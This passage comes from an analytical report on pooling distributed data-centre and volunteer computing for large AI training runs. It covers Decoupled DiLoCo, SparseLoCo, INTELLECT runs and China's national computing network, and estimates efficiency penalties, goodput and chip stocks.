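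Google's remedy, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), divides the chips into learners, each of which holds a copy of the model and trains at its own pace. A central program called the syncer holds the shared version of the model. It runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips, and has a part assigned to each learner.

After each step, a learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due for synchronisation, the syncer waits only for a minimum number of learners, called the quorum. It collects the fragment from those that have reported, gives missing learners a weight of zero, carries out the outer step and sends out the result. Learners continue training in the meantime and overwrite their version of the fragment when the new one arrives.

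In most of the tests the quorum was one. Used alone, such a low quorum would often make the syncer merge the work of only the fastest learner. So the syncer also allows a grace window, a short extra wait for others to report. The window has to fit into the slack that remains before the learners need the result:

slack = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

The team set τ, the number of steps allowed for the exchange, to two. The grace window uses only part of the slack, so it includes more learners without delaying any of them.

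Learners that work at different speeds should not count equally. The syncer weights each one by this formula:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

A learner that has taken half as many steps as another, with batches of the same size, gets half the weight. A learner that has taken the same number of steps with batches twice as large gets four times the weight, because it has processed twice as much text and larger batches give more accurate gradients.

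Merging becomes harder as the number of learners grows. The team found that outer gradients from different learners are almost at right angles to one another, so they partly cancel when averaged, and the average of eight is about a third as long as each one. For most of the model, the team therefore averaged the lengths and directions separately and then recombined them. With 16 learners, this raised a small model's average text score from 52.7 to 54.5.

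### Goodput

Large clusters lose a lot of time to failures. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Goodput is the share of a cluster's time that goes into useful training steps. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives these simulated figures:

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
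| One group, stops at every failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One group, drops the failed chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the announcement on Google DeepMind's website, compares the 88 per cent with 27 per cent. The fairer comparison is with 58 per cent, because Google already had software that carries on with the remaining chips when some fail, as its report on Gemini 2.5 describes. On that comparison, Decoupled DiLoCo gets about one and a half times as much useful work from the same chips, instead of more than three times.

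Google used on the order of a thousand chips, not a million, and had a program generate the failures that a larger cluster would have. It chose a failure rate of once a year per chip as a deliberately harsh test and assumed that reconfiguration takes tens of seconds. The gap would be smaller with more reliable chips.

A state pool would also have causes of failure that Google's simulation leaves out. For example, a court might return one of five campuses to its owner halfway through a run. In an ordinary synchronised run, engineers would have to reorganise the work around the loss. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the syncer would leave out the lost campus and the other four could go on training.

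### The run across four American regions

Google has also used the method over real distances to train a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners: one in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. Douillard puts the bandwidth between regions at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can usually provide. The exchanges fitted within a single training step, so the run was about as fast as one with all learners in the same data centre.

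Ordinary data parallelism over the same lines was more than 20 times slower. At 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a full 16-bit gradient for this model takes 38 to 96 seconds to send, while one of 24 fragments takes 2 to 4 seconds. The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large synchronised run would reserve more bandwidth. The result is stronger evidence that Decoupled DiLoCo works with limited bandwidth than that it beats ordinary training when bandwidth is ample.

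The announcement's most striking bandwidth figures, 0.84 gigabits per second against 198, come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres. The simulation assumed that each step takes one second and that chips spend 95 per cent of their time computing. Of the 236-fold difference, a factor of 24 comes from communicating less often and a factor of 4 from using 4-bit numbers. The remaining factor of about 2.5 presumably comes from sending data while the chips compute. With five-second steps, the figures fall to 0.17 and 40.

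Decoupled DiLoCo's benchmark scores were close to those of ordinary data-parallel training in models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. At 9 billion, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners averaged 68.0 on text tasks, against 67.8 for data-parallel training, and 55.3 on image tasks, against 56.2. Its image scores were slightly lower at all three sizes. Two mixture-of-experts models, which use 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters per token, also did about as well as with ordinary training.

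The team then gave three versions of the 5-billion-parameter model the same further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Both Decoupled DiLoCo versions did better than the ordinary one at school mathematics but worse on a test of general knowledge, where they scored about 18.5 points and the ordinary version scored 21.4.

All of these runs are small. One of the largest, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 17,000 times as much. No public test since April 2026 has used Decoupled DiLoCo on a larger model. The models that Koneputugodage and colleagues trained in June had up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Volunteers have trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with SparseLoCo, a related method, but that run was also far below frontier scale.

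### Borrowed chips

Adding or removing chips interrupts an ordinary training run. Decoupled DiLoCo tested whether its method could make better use of chips that are free only at night or between other jobs. Four learners trained a 2-billion-parameter model throughout, and one to twelve more joined for periods that covered half of the total computing.

With four extra learners, the DiLoCo run took 75 per cent of its original time, and with twelve it took 62 per cent. Data parallelism took 102 and 80 per cent, so it saved time only when the borrowed capacity was large. Average test scores barely changed in either case. The DiLoCo times are what we would expect if joining and leaving added no time. For example, doing half the work at double speed saves a quarter of the time. A government should therefore treat these savings as the most it could gain.

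Joining a run takes more bandwidth than taking part in it. A new learner has to copy the parameters and AdamW's two running averages from another learner, or three numbers per parameter. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, that is 48 terabits, which takes more than three hours on a line of 4 gigabits per second. The other learners can keep training for up to H steps during the copy, but then they have to wait. If H is 100 and each step takes ten seconds, the line needs 48 gigabits per second to avoid any waiting. A government could accept a delay of a few hours for a campus that joins once and stays, but not for one that leaves and rejoins every night.

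### Mixed chips

In the 2023 version of DiLoCo, chips at one site had to match, but different sites could use different types. Decoupled DiLoCo tested this with eight learners, four on each of two generations of Google's TPUs. The paper's text gives the types as TPU v5e and v5p, but its results table and the announcement give them as v6e and v5p. The slowest learners were 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 per cent of artificial variation.

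When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84 per cent. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100 per cent, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window, a short wait by the syncer, raised the score to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100 per cent. The grace window is therefore essential in a pool with chips of different speeds.

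The test is encouraging for a pool of mixed campuses, but it used only Google's chips, so it does not cover different makes of chip in one run. The differences in speed were also modest. Colossus 2 has 1.7 times the computing power of Google's Pryor site. If the two took steps at the same rate, with batch sizes proportional to their computing power, the syncer's formula would give Colossus 2 three times Pryor's weight.

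### What each added learner costs

The main doubt about DiLoCo is whether quality suffers as more sites join. Charles and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight copies, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

N is the number of parameters and M the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight raises the loss by 2.4 per cent. To bring it back down, a developer needs a model with about 28 per cent more parameters and 28 per cent more training text, which takes about 1.6 times the computing. Epoch AI estimates from the same study that eight copies need 1.5 times the computing, and that 10,000 copies would need six times if the trend continued.

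The formula probably overstates the penalty for large models, because it applies the same percentage at every size. The measured penalty for eight copies compared with ordinary data parallelism fell from 3.9 per cent in the smallest model to 1.1 per cent in the 2.4-billion-parameter one. According to the study's scaling curve, a developer could make up for that 1.1 per cent with about 25 per cent more computing.

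The penalty may not keep falling to zero as models grow. The study's separate curves for each number of copies imply that DiLoCo should match data parallelism at roughly 4 billion parameters with four copies, and at roughly 10 billion with eight. But when Charles and colleagues trained larger models with four copies, the loss was 0.18 per cent higher than with data parallelism at 4 billion parameters and 0.29 per cent higher at 10 billion. These penalties are small, equivalent to at most about 6 per cent more computing, but they did not shrink between the two model sizes.

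Decoupled DiLoCo later found parity, but benchmark scores are too coarse to settle the matter. In its tests, ten times as much training text raised the text score of an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model by 6.7 points. On that scale, a 25 per cent difference in computing corresponds to about 0.6 points and a 50 per cent difference to about 1.2. Scores for the same method varied by nearly a point between runs, so a moderate penalty could easily go unnoticed.

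Longer training gives Google's claim more support. When the team trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners scored slightly higher, with 64.9 against 64.5 on text and 52.1 against 50.6 on images. In a short run without failures, 16 learners did worse than eight, averaging 33.6 on images compared with 37.6. The team expects larger models and more training text to reduce this gap.

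The team acknowledges that a small independent trial, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), found a version of DiLoCo worse than data parallelism even in pre-training. Good results may depend on tuning. According to Charles and colleagues, the best size for the outer step depends on the number of copies and the interval but hardly at all on the size of the model, so engineers can tune it on small models.

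For eight learners, a factor between 1 and 1.5 covers most of the evidence. Estimates for dozens of sites are much less certain.

### A pool of large campuses

Pooling is worthwhile even at the pessimistic end of that range. Epoch AI's reading implies a penalty factor of about 1.4 for five sites, so the 4.4 million H100-equivalents at the five largest American campuses would do the work of 3.2 million. That is nearly three times what Colossus 2 has alone. With no penalty, it would be four times.

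Small sites add much less. If the loss keeps growing on the same trend, going from five learners to six would reduce the pool's effective computing by about 3.6 per cent. A sixth site would need more than about 160,000 H100-equivalents to make up for that. Epoch AI's design with 23 sites and 9 million H100-equivalents would have the effective computing of about 4.9 million. A government could avoid part of this loss by joining neighbouring campuses with fast fibre and running each group as one learner, since the chips inside a learner can use ordinary data parallelism.

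Memory also rules out the smallest sites. Every learner must hold a full copy of the model. At 32-bit precision, the parameters and AdamW's averages take 12 bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 12 terabytes, the memory of about 150 H100s, plus memory for calculations. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would need nearly 11,000 H100s. DiLoCo's outer step adds two thirds to these totals, though most of that addition can stay in a server's ordinary memory. A large campus can easily meet these requirements, but many universities and small firms can't.

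DiLoCo may also help with the limit on batch size. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch for eight copies of a model was about twice as large as for one, though they measured this only in models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. If this holds for frontier models, a government could use more chips on a model of a given size before the extra text in each batch stopped helping.

The data-centre journalist Rich Miller argues in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (2026) that the method can add capacity from elsewhere, but that the largest models will still need purpose-built clusters with very fast internal networks. That is compatible with a pool of a few giant campuses, each acting as one or more learners.

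A government might not need Google's help to try Decoupled DiLoCo. Google has published the algorithms, and outside developers have released an open-source version of the original DiLoCo. But the software that runs Decoupled DiLoCo is built on Pathways, Google's system for coordinating large numbers of chips. Engineers elsewhere would have to write an equivalent and test it on progressively larger models, and any weeks they spent on this would leave less time for the run.

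## Training runs by volunteers and small firms over the internet

Volunteers and small companies have used DiLoCo and related methods to train models on machines with many owners and ordinary internet connections. These runs are the hardest test of pooling so far, and they worked, but they were tiny. Colossus 2, at 30 per cent utilisation, could do the arithmetic of the largest run in under half an hour. A government would gain almost nothing by adding such small clusters to a pre-training run, though it could use some of them to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning.

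Without low-communication methods, training runs over the internet would take far too long. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange of DeepSeek-V3's gradient would take eight days and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

### INTELLECT-1

In autumn 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens in 42 days. Thirty companies and individuals lent servers with eight H100s each in North America, Europe and Asia (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). At most 14 servers, or 112 chips, took part at once. The connections between them carried 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second.

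Each server trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then exchanged 8-bit updates with the others around a ring. When all the servers were in the United States, a typical exchange took 103 seconds and the chips spent 96 per cent of their time computing. With servers on three continents, a typical exchange took nearly eight minutes and computing time fell to 83 per cent.

Fast connections could also slow down suddenly for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring all the connections and rearranged the ring to avoid the slowest. A new server needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy the model, and the team made the others wait because training went more smoothly that way. When 4 of 12 servers dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy. A state pool that suddenly lost two of its five campuses might have to do the same.

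INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25. Meta's first LLaMA models, trained on the same number of tokens in a data centre, scored 35.1 with 7 billion parameters and 46.9 with 13 billion. The training texts differed, so these scores don't isolate the effect of scattering the chips. In a more favourable comparison, Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computing.

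### Covenant-72B and SparseLoCo

The next big step came in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, in a run open to anyone with the right hardware. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Up to 20 participants contributed to each update, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

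The method, SparseLoCo, starts like DiLoCo, with 30 steps of training between exchanges. Each participant then cuts its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block, counting large negative numbers as large. Each number takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block. Compared with sending every number at 32 bits, the saving is:

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × (2 + 12)) ≈ 146

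This leaves out more than 98 per cent of the numbers in every round. To avoid losing them for good, each participant keeps a running leftover:

candidate = 0.95 × old leftover + new update

new leftover = candidate − part sent

If a parameter moves by the same small amount in every round, its leftover grows towards 20 times that amount and at some point is probably large enough to be among the 64 that are sent. The rounding errors from the 2-bit format also go into the leftover, which may be why 2-bit numbers worked here although they did badly in Google's tests. Each participant then averages the updates from all the others and applies the result to its copy of the model, without the momentum that DiLoCo uses.

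Lidin and colleagues report that participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and spent about 70 seconds communicating, so their chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time, on connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, and each participant has to download 19 of them, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The limit may have applied to each of the eight chips separately, which would have given a participant about 4 gigabits per second, a data-centre connection rather than a home one.

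The amount each participant must download also grows with the number of participants. Ring all-reduce would normally avoid this, but SparseLoCo participants each send a different subset of values, so the sum of many updates would contain few zeros and lose the compression. Each participant in a run of 200 would need about ten times the download capacity of one in a run of 20, unless groups of participants combined their updates first.

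Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU. On the same version of the test, Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6, and K2, an open model of similar size, scored 65.5. Both were trained on conventional clusters. Covenant-72B did worse than both on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. After further training for conversation, it scored 63.9 on school mathematics, against 79.0 for K2. The three models learned from different texts, so the scores can't rule out that training over the internet made Covenant-72B moderately worse.

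Training over the internet can also go badly. The start-up Nous Research used a different low-communication method to train Consilience 40B. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the model scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing.

### Checking work from strangers

An open run is vulnerable to cheating. Participants in Covenant-72B earned rewards through a cryptocurrency network called Bittensor, and someone could have tried to collect a reward by sending random numbers or copying another participant's update.

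A system called Gauntlet guarded against this. A program called the validator took a sample of the updates in each round, applied each one to the model and measured whether the model then predicted a small batch of text better. Each participant also had its own assigned text to train on. If an update improved predictions on other text more than on the assigned text, the participant had probably not done its own work, and the validator gave it a negative score. Because a single test on a small batch is noisy, the validator kept a ranking over many rounds. The software also scaled each update against the median size, so that no participant could dominate the average by sending huge numbers.

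Because of these precautions, nearly a third of the submitted work did not go into the model. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but only 16.9 of the updates counted. The organisers rejected some for poor quality and left out others because they kept a few participants in reserve to replace any who dropped out.

### INTELLECT-2 and scattered rollouts

Prime Intellect's second model shows that scattered machines are better suited to generating rollouts than to training. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company took QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and gave it more reinforcement learning on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. A trusted cluster did all the training. Volunteers' machines around the world, more than 800 by Epoch AI's count, generated the rollouts, which took over four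 times as much computing as the training.

In each round, the cluster sent the new 62-gigabyte version of the model to relay servers, and the volunteers downloaded it from them. This took 14 minutes on average. The volunteers' machines then wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems and sent them back for checking. In the main experiment, collecting enough checked answers for a round took about 29 minutes from the end of the download, and the cluster needed about 21 minutes to train on them. If the cluster and the volunteers had waited for each other, the chips would have been idle most of the time. So the volunteers kept answering problems with the copy they had, which was usually two steps out of date.

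An outdated copy of the model is good enough to write rollouts because a rollout is only text. The checking program can grade an answer from any version of the model, and the cluster then calculates the gradient with its current parameters. In pre-training, by contrast, a late gradient was calculated for parameters that the model no longer has. Each step of reinforcement learning also changes the model very little, so a copy two steps behind writes much the same answers as the latest one. The training rule limits how far any one answer can move the model, which reduces the harm from an answer that the current version would hardly ever give.

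Before the main run, the team tested delays of up to four steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The rewards rose just as they did without any delay. This is good evidence that such delays don't harm the training of small models, but larger models may be more sensitive, and the team did find them less stable in training.

Volunteers could also cheat here, for example by answering with a smaller model. Each machine therefore had to submit a compact fingerprint of the model's internal numbers as it wrote the answer. A trusted validator could recalculate those numbers up to 100 times faster than the machine had produced the answer, because it could process all the tokens of the finished text at once. Making the fingerprints slowed the volunteers' machines by only about 1 per cent.

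INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Scores rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on programming, while its ability to follow instructions fell a little. QwQ-32B had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The run is much better evidence that the logistics work than that scattered rollouts can produce a leading model.

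### How much frontier work suits scattered machines

The share of a frontier run that a government could scatter in this way depends on how much of the run is reinforcement learning. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed reinforcement learning using about as much computing as pre-training, or about half the total. If rollouts took four fifths of the reinforcement learning, as in INTELLECT-2, scattered machines could have done 40 per cent of the run. If reinforcement learning took a fifth of the total, the figure would be 16 per cent. The range is wide because developers rarely publish the split.

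A frontier effort also includes experiments, many of which fit on one modest cluster. A government could run those smaller experiments at smaller sites and keep its largest campuses for pre-training.

But rollouts from a frontier model need better machines than INTELLECT-2's volunteers had. A trillion parameters at 16 bits take 2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s. At the 590 megabits per second that INTELLECT-2 achieved, sending each new version of the model would take seven and a half hours. To receive it in 14 minutes, every site would need about 19 gigabits per second. A cluster with a few hundred chips and a good fibre connection could take part, but a home computer could not.

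### The distance to the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest pre-training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than Grok 4. The computing used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest internet run to date, but it did not narrow the gap with frontier runs. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, still about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. Frontier runs have kept growing, and on trend, one in December 2026 would use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4, or about 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

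A single modest cluster can do more than the whole Covenant network. Stanford University's open research project Marin began training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026 on about 800 chips in 11 Nvidia racks and planned to finish in about three months, according to 虎嗅网's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026).

| Run | Where | FLOP | Time on Colossus 2 at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 6 × 10²² | 3 minutes |
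| Covenant-72B | internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 24 minutes |
| Marin 535B (planned) | one cluster | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 2 hours |
| Grok 4 | data centre | 5 × 10²⁶ | 17 days |

With 20 participants, the network behind Covenant-72B processed about 236 million tokens every 21 minutes. That works out at an effective speed of 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, nearly 4,000 times slower than a frontier data centre. Epoch AI's estimate of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than the data centre, looks too high. It is close to the theoretical 8-bit speed of all the chips on the network.

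Epoch AI looked at two older projects to gauge how far such networks could grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, enough over 100 days for a training run the size of GPT-4's. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips and buildings could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's own machines can't train models, so this shows only how much money a scattered network can attract. Epoch AI concludes that internet runs have room to grow but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

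### With a state in charge

A government would find some of this easier. It would know whose machines it was using, and could pay the owners rent or give them priority orders instead of rewarding them in cryptocurrency. It could also count on them to stay. During the Covenant run, participation fell below what the organisers had planned, so they had to lengthen the training schedule to reach their target number of tokens. A government wouldn't need to discard a third of the work either, although it might keep some of the checks in case an unwilling owner or a hostile employee tried to sabotage the run.

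Secrecy would be much harder. Every Covenant participant held a full copy of the model, and so did every machine that generated rollouts for INTELLECT-2. A government that used hundreds of small sites would have to protect the model at each one, and hundreds of owners would know about the project. The start-up Pluralis Research splits the model between machines, so that none needs to hold all of it. This would make theft harder and allow machines with less memory to take part, but Pluralis has only trained models of about 8 billion parameters this way.

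The main obstacle is that each small cluster adds little computing. To match Grok 4 in 100 days at the speed of Covenant's participants, a government would need about 14,400 groups of eight B200s, equivalent to 290,000 H100s in total. If each group kept its batch size, every step would use 5.7 billion tokens, five times the already very large batch in Epoch AI's design for 23 sites. Epoch AI also extrapolates a sixfold loss of efficiency for 10,000 copies, which would raise the requirement to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could do the same work in 17 days.

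A government with access to the largest campuses would therefore leave small clusters out of pre-training. It might use the better-connected ones for rollouts, but it could get much of the same benefit by moving customers' work from the large campuses to the small clusters.

If a treaty had closed the largest campuses or put inspectors in them, however, small clusters might hold the only chips a government could use without being noticed. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for regulating AI assume that frontier training needs large sites that governments can easily watch. The Covenant run shows that a state could train a useful model without large sites. For a frontier run, though, it would have to coordinate thousands of small clusters or find medium-sized sites that the inspectors had missed.

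## China's national computing network and its mobilisation law

China's government has spent years trying to join data centres across the country into one system, and probably no other state has tried as hard. It has concentrated most of the country's AI computing power in eight regions and monitors much of it from a single platform. It also has a mobilisation law, revised in August 2026, that lets it take over private equipment in an emergency, a power that American presidents lost in 1953.

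But China has far fewer chips to pool. Its whole stock in mid-2026 was probably around 2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than the 1.74 million that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Most of China's demand for computing comes from the east, where data centres are expensive to build and run. The west has plenty of wind and solar power but few customers. Under its Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, the government chose eight regions as national computing hubs, some of them in the west. Western data centres were to take heavy work that could wait, leaving jobs that needed an instant response to eastern ones. This looked attractive because power was cheaper in the west. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* reports that solar power from some western projects costs as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up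 to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east.

Local officials offered subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks to attract investment. Shaanxi was not one of the chosen regions, but it built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of being added. By 2024 the programme had 633 large data centres in operation. Xi Jinping complained at a Party meeting about the rush into AI, computing power and electric cars, and asked whether every province had to develop the same industries.

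Customers did not follow, and some western data centres ran at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, well below the government's goal of more than 60 per cent. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which draws on Reuters reporting from 2025, many investors had assumed that state companies and government agencies would buy the capacity. Remote sites also lacked fibre and skilled staff. The government wanted delays of no more than 20 milliseconds across the network, and many western centres missed that target.

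Several of these problems would matter less to a state training run than to ordinary customers. A delay of 20 milliseconds can spoil a financial service, but Nvidia trained a model across 1,000 km with a 21-millisecond round trip and lost less than 4 per cent of its training speed. A government can also use a half-empty data centre more easily than a full one, because it has fewer customers to displace. The United States, by contrast, has little idle capacity.

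It is unclear how many AI chips are idle in these places. The figure of 20 to 30 per cent covers data centres in general, many of which contain ordinary servers that are useless for training a large model. It may also be out of date. *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (People's Daily, 2026) describes server racks running at full capacity in Qingyang, a hub in the western province of Gansu. People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper and has reason to present the programme as a success, but the report is plausible because demand for AI has grown everywhere since 2025.

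The government has also tried to stop the overbuilding. Developers or officials scrapped more than 100 data centre projects over 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. Beijing banned small computing projects funded by local authorities and restricted new large data centres in cities where existing ones were less than half used. These rules should leave China with fewer, larger sites, which are easier to pool.

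Hubs can grow quickly. Qingyang had no large server halls when the government chose it in 2021, but by the end of 2025 it had more than 110,000 petaFLOPS of computing capacity. Capacity is expected to pass 200,000 petaFLOPS by the end of 2026, with 22 more buildings planned for that year. One petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of one H100 with 16-bit numbers.

### The plan for one national network

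In 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was working with the three state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, on a cloud platform that would sell the country's unused computing power. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for a "national integrated computing power network".

The most advanced part is a test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which shows how much AI computing power each region has and how busy it is. In June 2026 the platform covered 1.37 million petaFLOPS, about 72 per cent of the national total. The eight hubs hold more than 80 per cent of that total, so the platform must miss at least a tenth of the hubs' computing power. But it gives officials much of the inventory that an American government would have to compile before it could pool anything.

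Scheduling is further behind. In June the National Data Administration, the agency in charge, was still promising to speed up deployment of the full monitoring and scheduling system. A standards committee has issued nine technical documents on how data centres should describe and share their resources. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's own scheduling product, said basic questions remain open, including how to schedule the computing power, whether one authority should do it, and how to divide the proceeds.

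The network also differs from pooling in its purpose, which is to send each job to a suitable data centre based on the job's urgency, its budget and the type of chip it needs. One official compared urgent jobs such as remote surgery to ambulances in an emergency lane, and said that training large models could wait in the ordinary lanes. Sites running separate jobs do not need to communicate with each other, but sites sharing a single training run do, and a system for distributing jobs does not provide the software or bandwidth for that.

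The scheduling system could still help a state training run indirectly. If it worked, officials could move customers' jobs from the largest clusters to smaller ones and free the large clusters for the run. In the United States, the government would need the cooperation of several competing cloud companies to do that.

### How many chips China has

If 1.37 million petaFLOPS is 72 per cent of the total, China had about 1.9 million petaFLOPS of AI computing power in June 2026. The article does not give the number format for its figure. Chinese statistics on AI computing normally count 16-bit operations, which would make the total equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. If the figure counts 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, the total is equivalent to about half as many H100s.

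Estimates of China's total computing power can be checked against its share of the world total, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 per cent by owner and 10 per cent by location. If sales grew on trend, chipmakers had sold about 33 million H100-equivalents worldwide by mid-2026.

| Basis of the estimate | China's stock in mid-2026 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Official total, if it counts 8-bit operations | 0.95 million |
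| 5% of world sales (chips owned by Chinese companies) | 1.6 million |
| Official total, if it counts 16-bit operations | 1.9 million |
| 10% of world sales (chips located in China) | 3.3 million |

The highest figure is probably too high, because it assumes that China kept its share of a fast-growing market even though restrictions stopped its big technology companies from buying Nvidia's best chips. A range of 1.5 to 2.5 million seems reasonable. At 1.9 million, China would have had about a twelfth of what the United States had at the same time.

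If China used all of those chips for a single run, at 30 per cent utilisation and with no losses from distance, it could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. If the trend holds, that will be the size of an ordinary frontier run in December 2026. China would need nearly all its chips for such a run, while a leading American company can do one with part of its own fleet.

The official figures break down computing capacity by location, not by owner. The large holders include the three state telecoms companies, private technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and computing centres funded by local governments. How the chips are divided among them is uncertain, though it would affect how a state training run began. The government appoints the heads of the telecoms companies and can simply order them to free up chips. Taking Alibaba's or ByteDance's chips would interrupt services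 that hundreds of millions of people use.

### The CENI test network

In December 2025 China commissioned the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), a research network that some reports call the Future Network Test Facility. According to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), it took over a decade to build and connects 40 cities with more than 55,000 km of optical lines. Researchers can run up to 4,096 tests on it at once.

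CENI is a deterministic network, meaning it reserves capacity and a time slot for each stream of data. On the ordinary internet, packets queue behind other traffic and arrive at unpredictable times. Predictable delivery helps synchronised training because all the chips have to wait for the last message.

In the best-known demonstration, CENI carried 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei, about 1,000 km away, in 1.6 hours. The speed is easy to work out:

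(72 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) / 5,760 seconds = 10¹¹ bits per second

CENI's transfer of 72 terabytes across 1,000 km in 1.6 hours ran at 100 gigabits per second, the capacity of one of its optical channels according to Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km*. That is a good speed for one sustained transfer but unremarkable for modern fibre, since a pair of fibres can carry about 500 times as much. Chinese reports said the same transfer would take 699 days over the ordinary internet. That works out to 9.5 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections, so most of the apparent 10,000-fold improvement comes from a weak comparison.

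CENI's director, Liu Yunjie, has also claimed that computing centres joined by the network reach 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single centre in AI training. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) relays the claim from the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Liu told China Daily that training a model of the 100-billion-parameter class across distant sites takes more than 500,000 steps, and that each takes about 16 seconds on CENI. At that rate, the whole run would last about 93 days.

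Neither article names a model or gives the number of chips, the number of sites or the distance between them. The number of chips matters most, because it determines how much bandwidth the run needs. It is also unclear whether Liu's team completed a training run or timed some steps and extrapolated the total time.

The step time does allow a rough estimate. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token, and the chips run at 30 per cent utilisation:

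| Tokens per batch | H100s needed for a 16-second step | Size of the full run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 125 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10 million | 1,250 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 63 million (DeepSeek-V3's largest) | 7,900 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Even in the last row, the run would be about 26 times smaller than Grok 4's. Models of this size more commonly use batches of one to ten million tokens, so the test probably used the equivalent of about a thousand H100s or fewer.

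For a run that small, 98 per cent efficiency is believable, since Nvidia's test with 3,072 chips came close to it. But Liu's team can't have reached it by sending an ordinary gradient over one 100-gigabit channel. The 16-bit gradient of a model with 100 billion parameters is 1.6 terabits, which would take 16 seconds to send, as long as the step. The chips could compute during part of that time, but not nearly all of it, because the gradient isn't ready until late in the step. The team must have used more channels, split the model into a pipeline, or synchronised less often. Other engineers can't tell how well a larger run would work without knowing which method the team used.

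### Enough fibre for low-communication training

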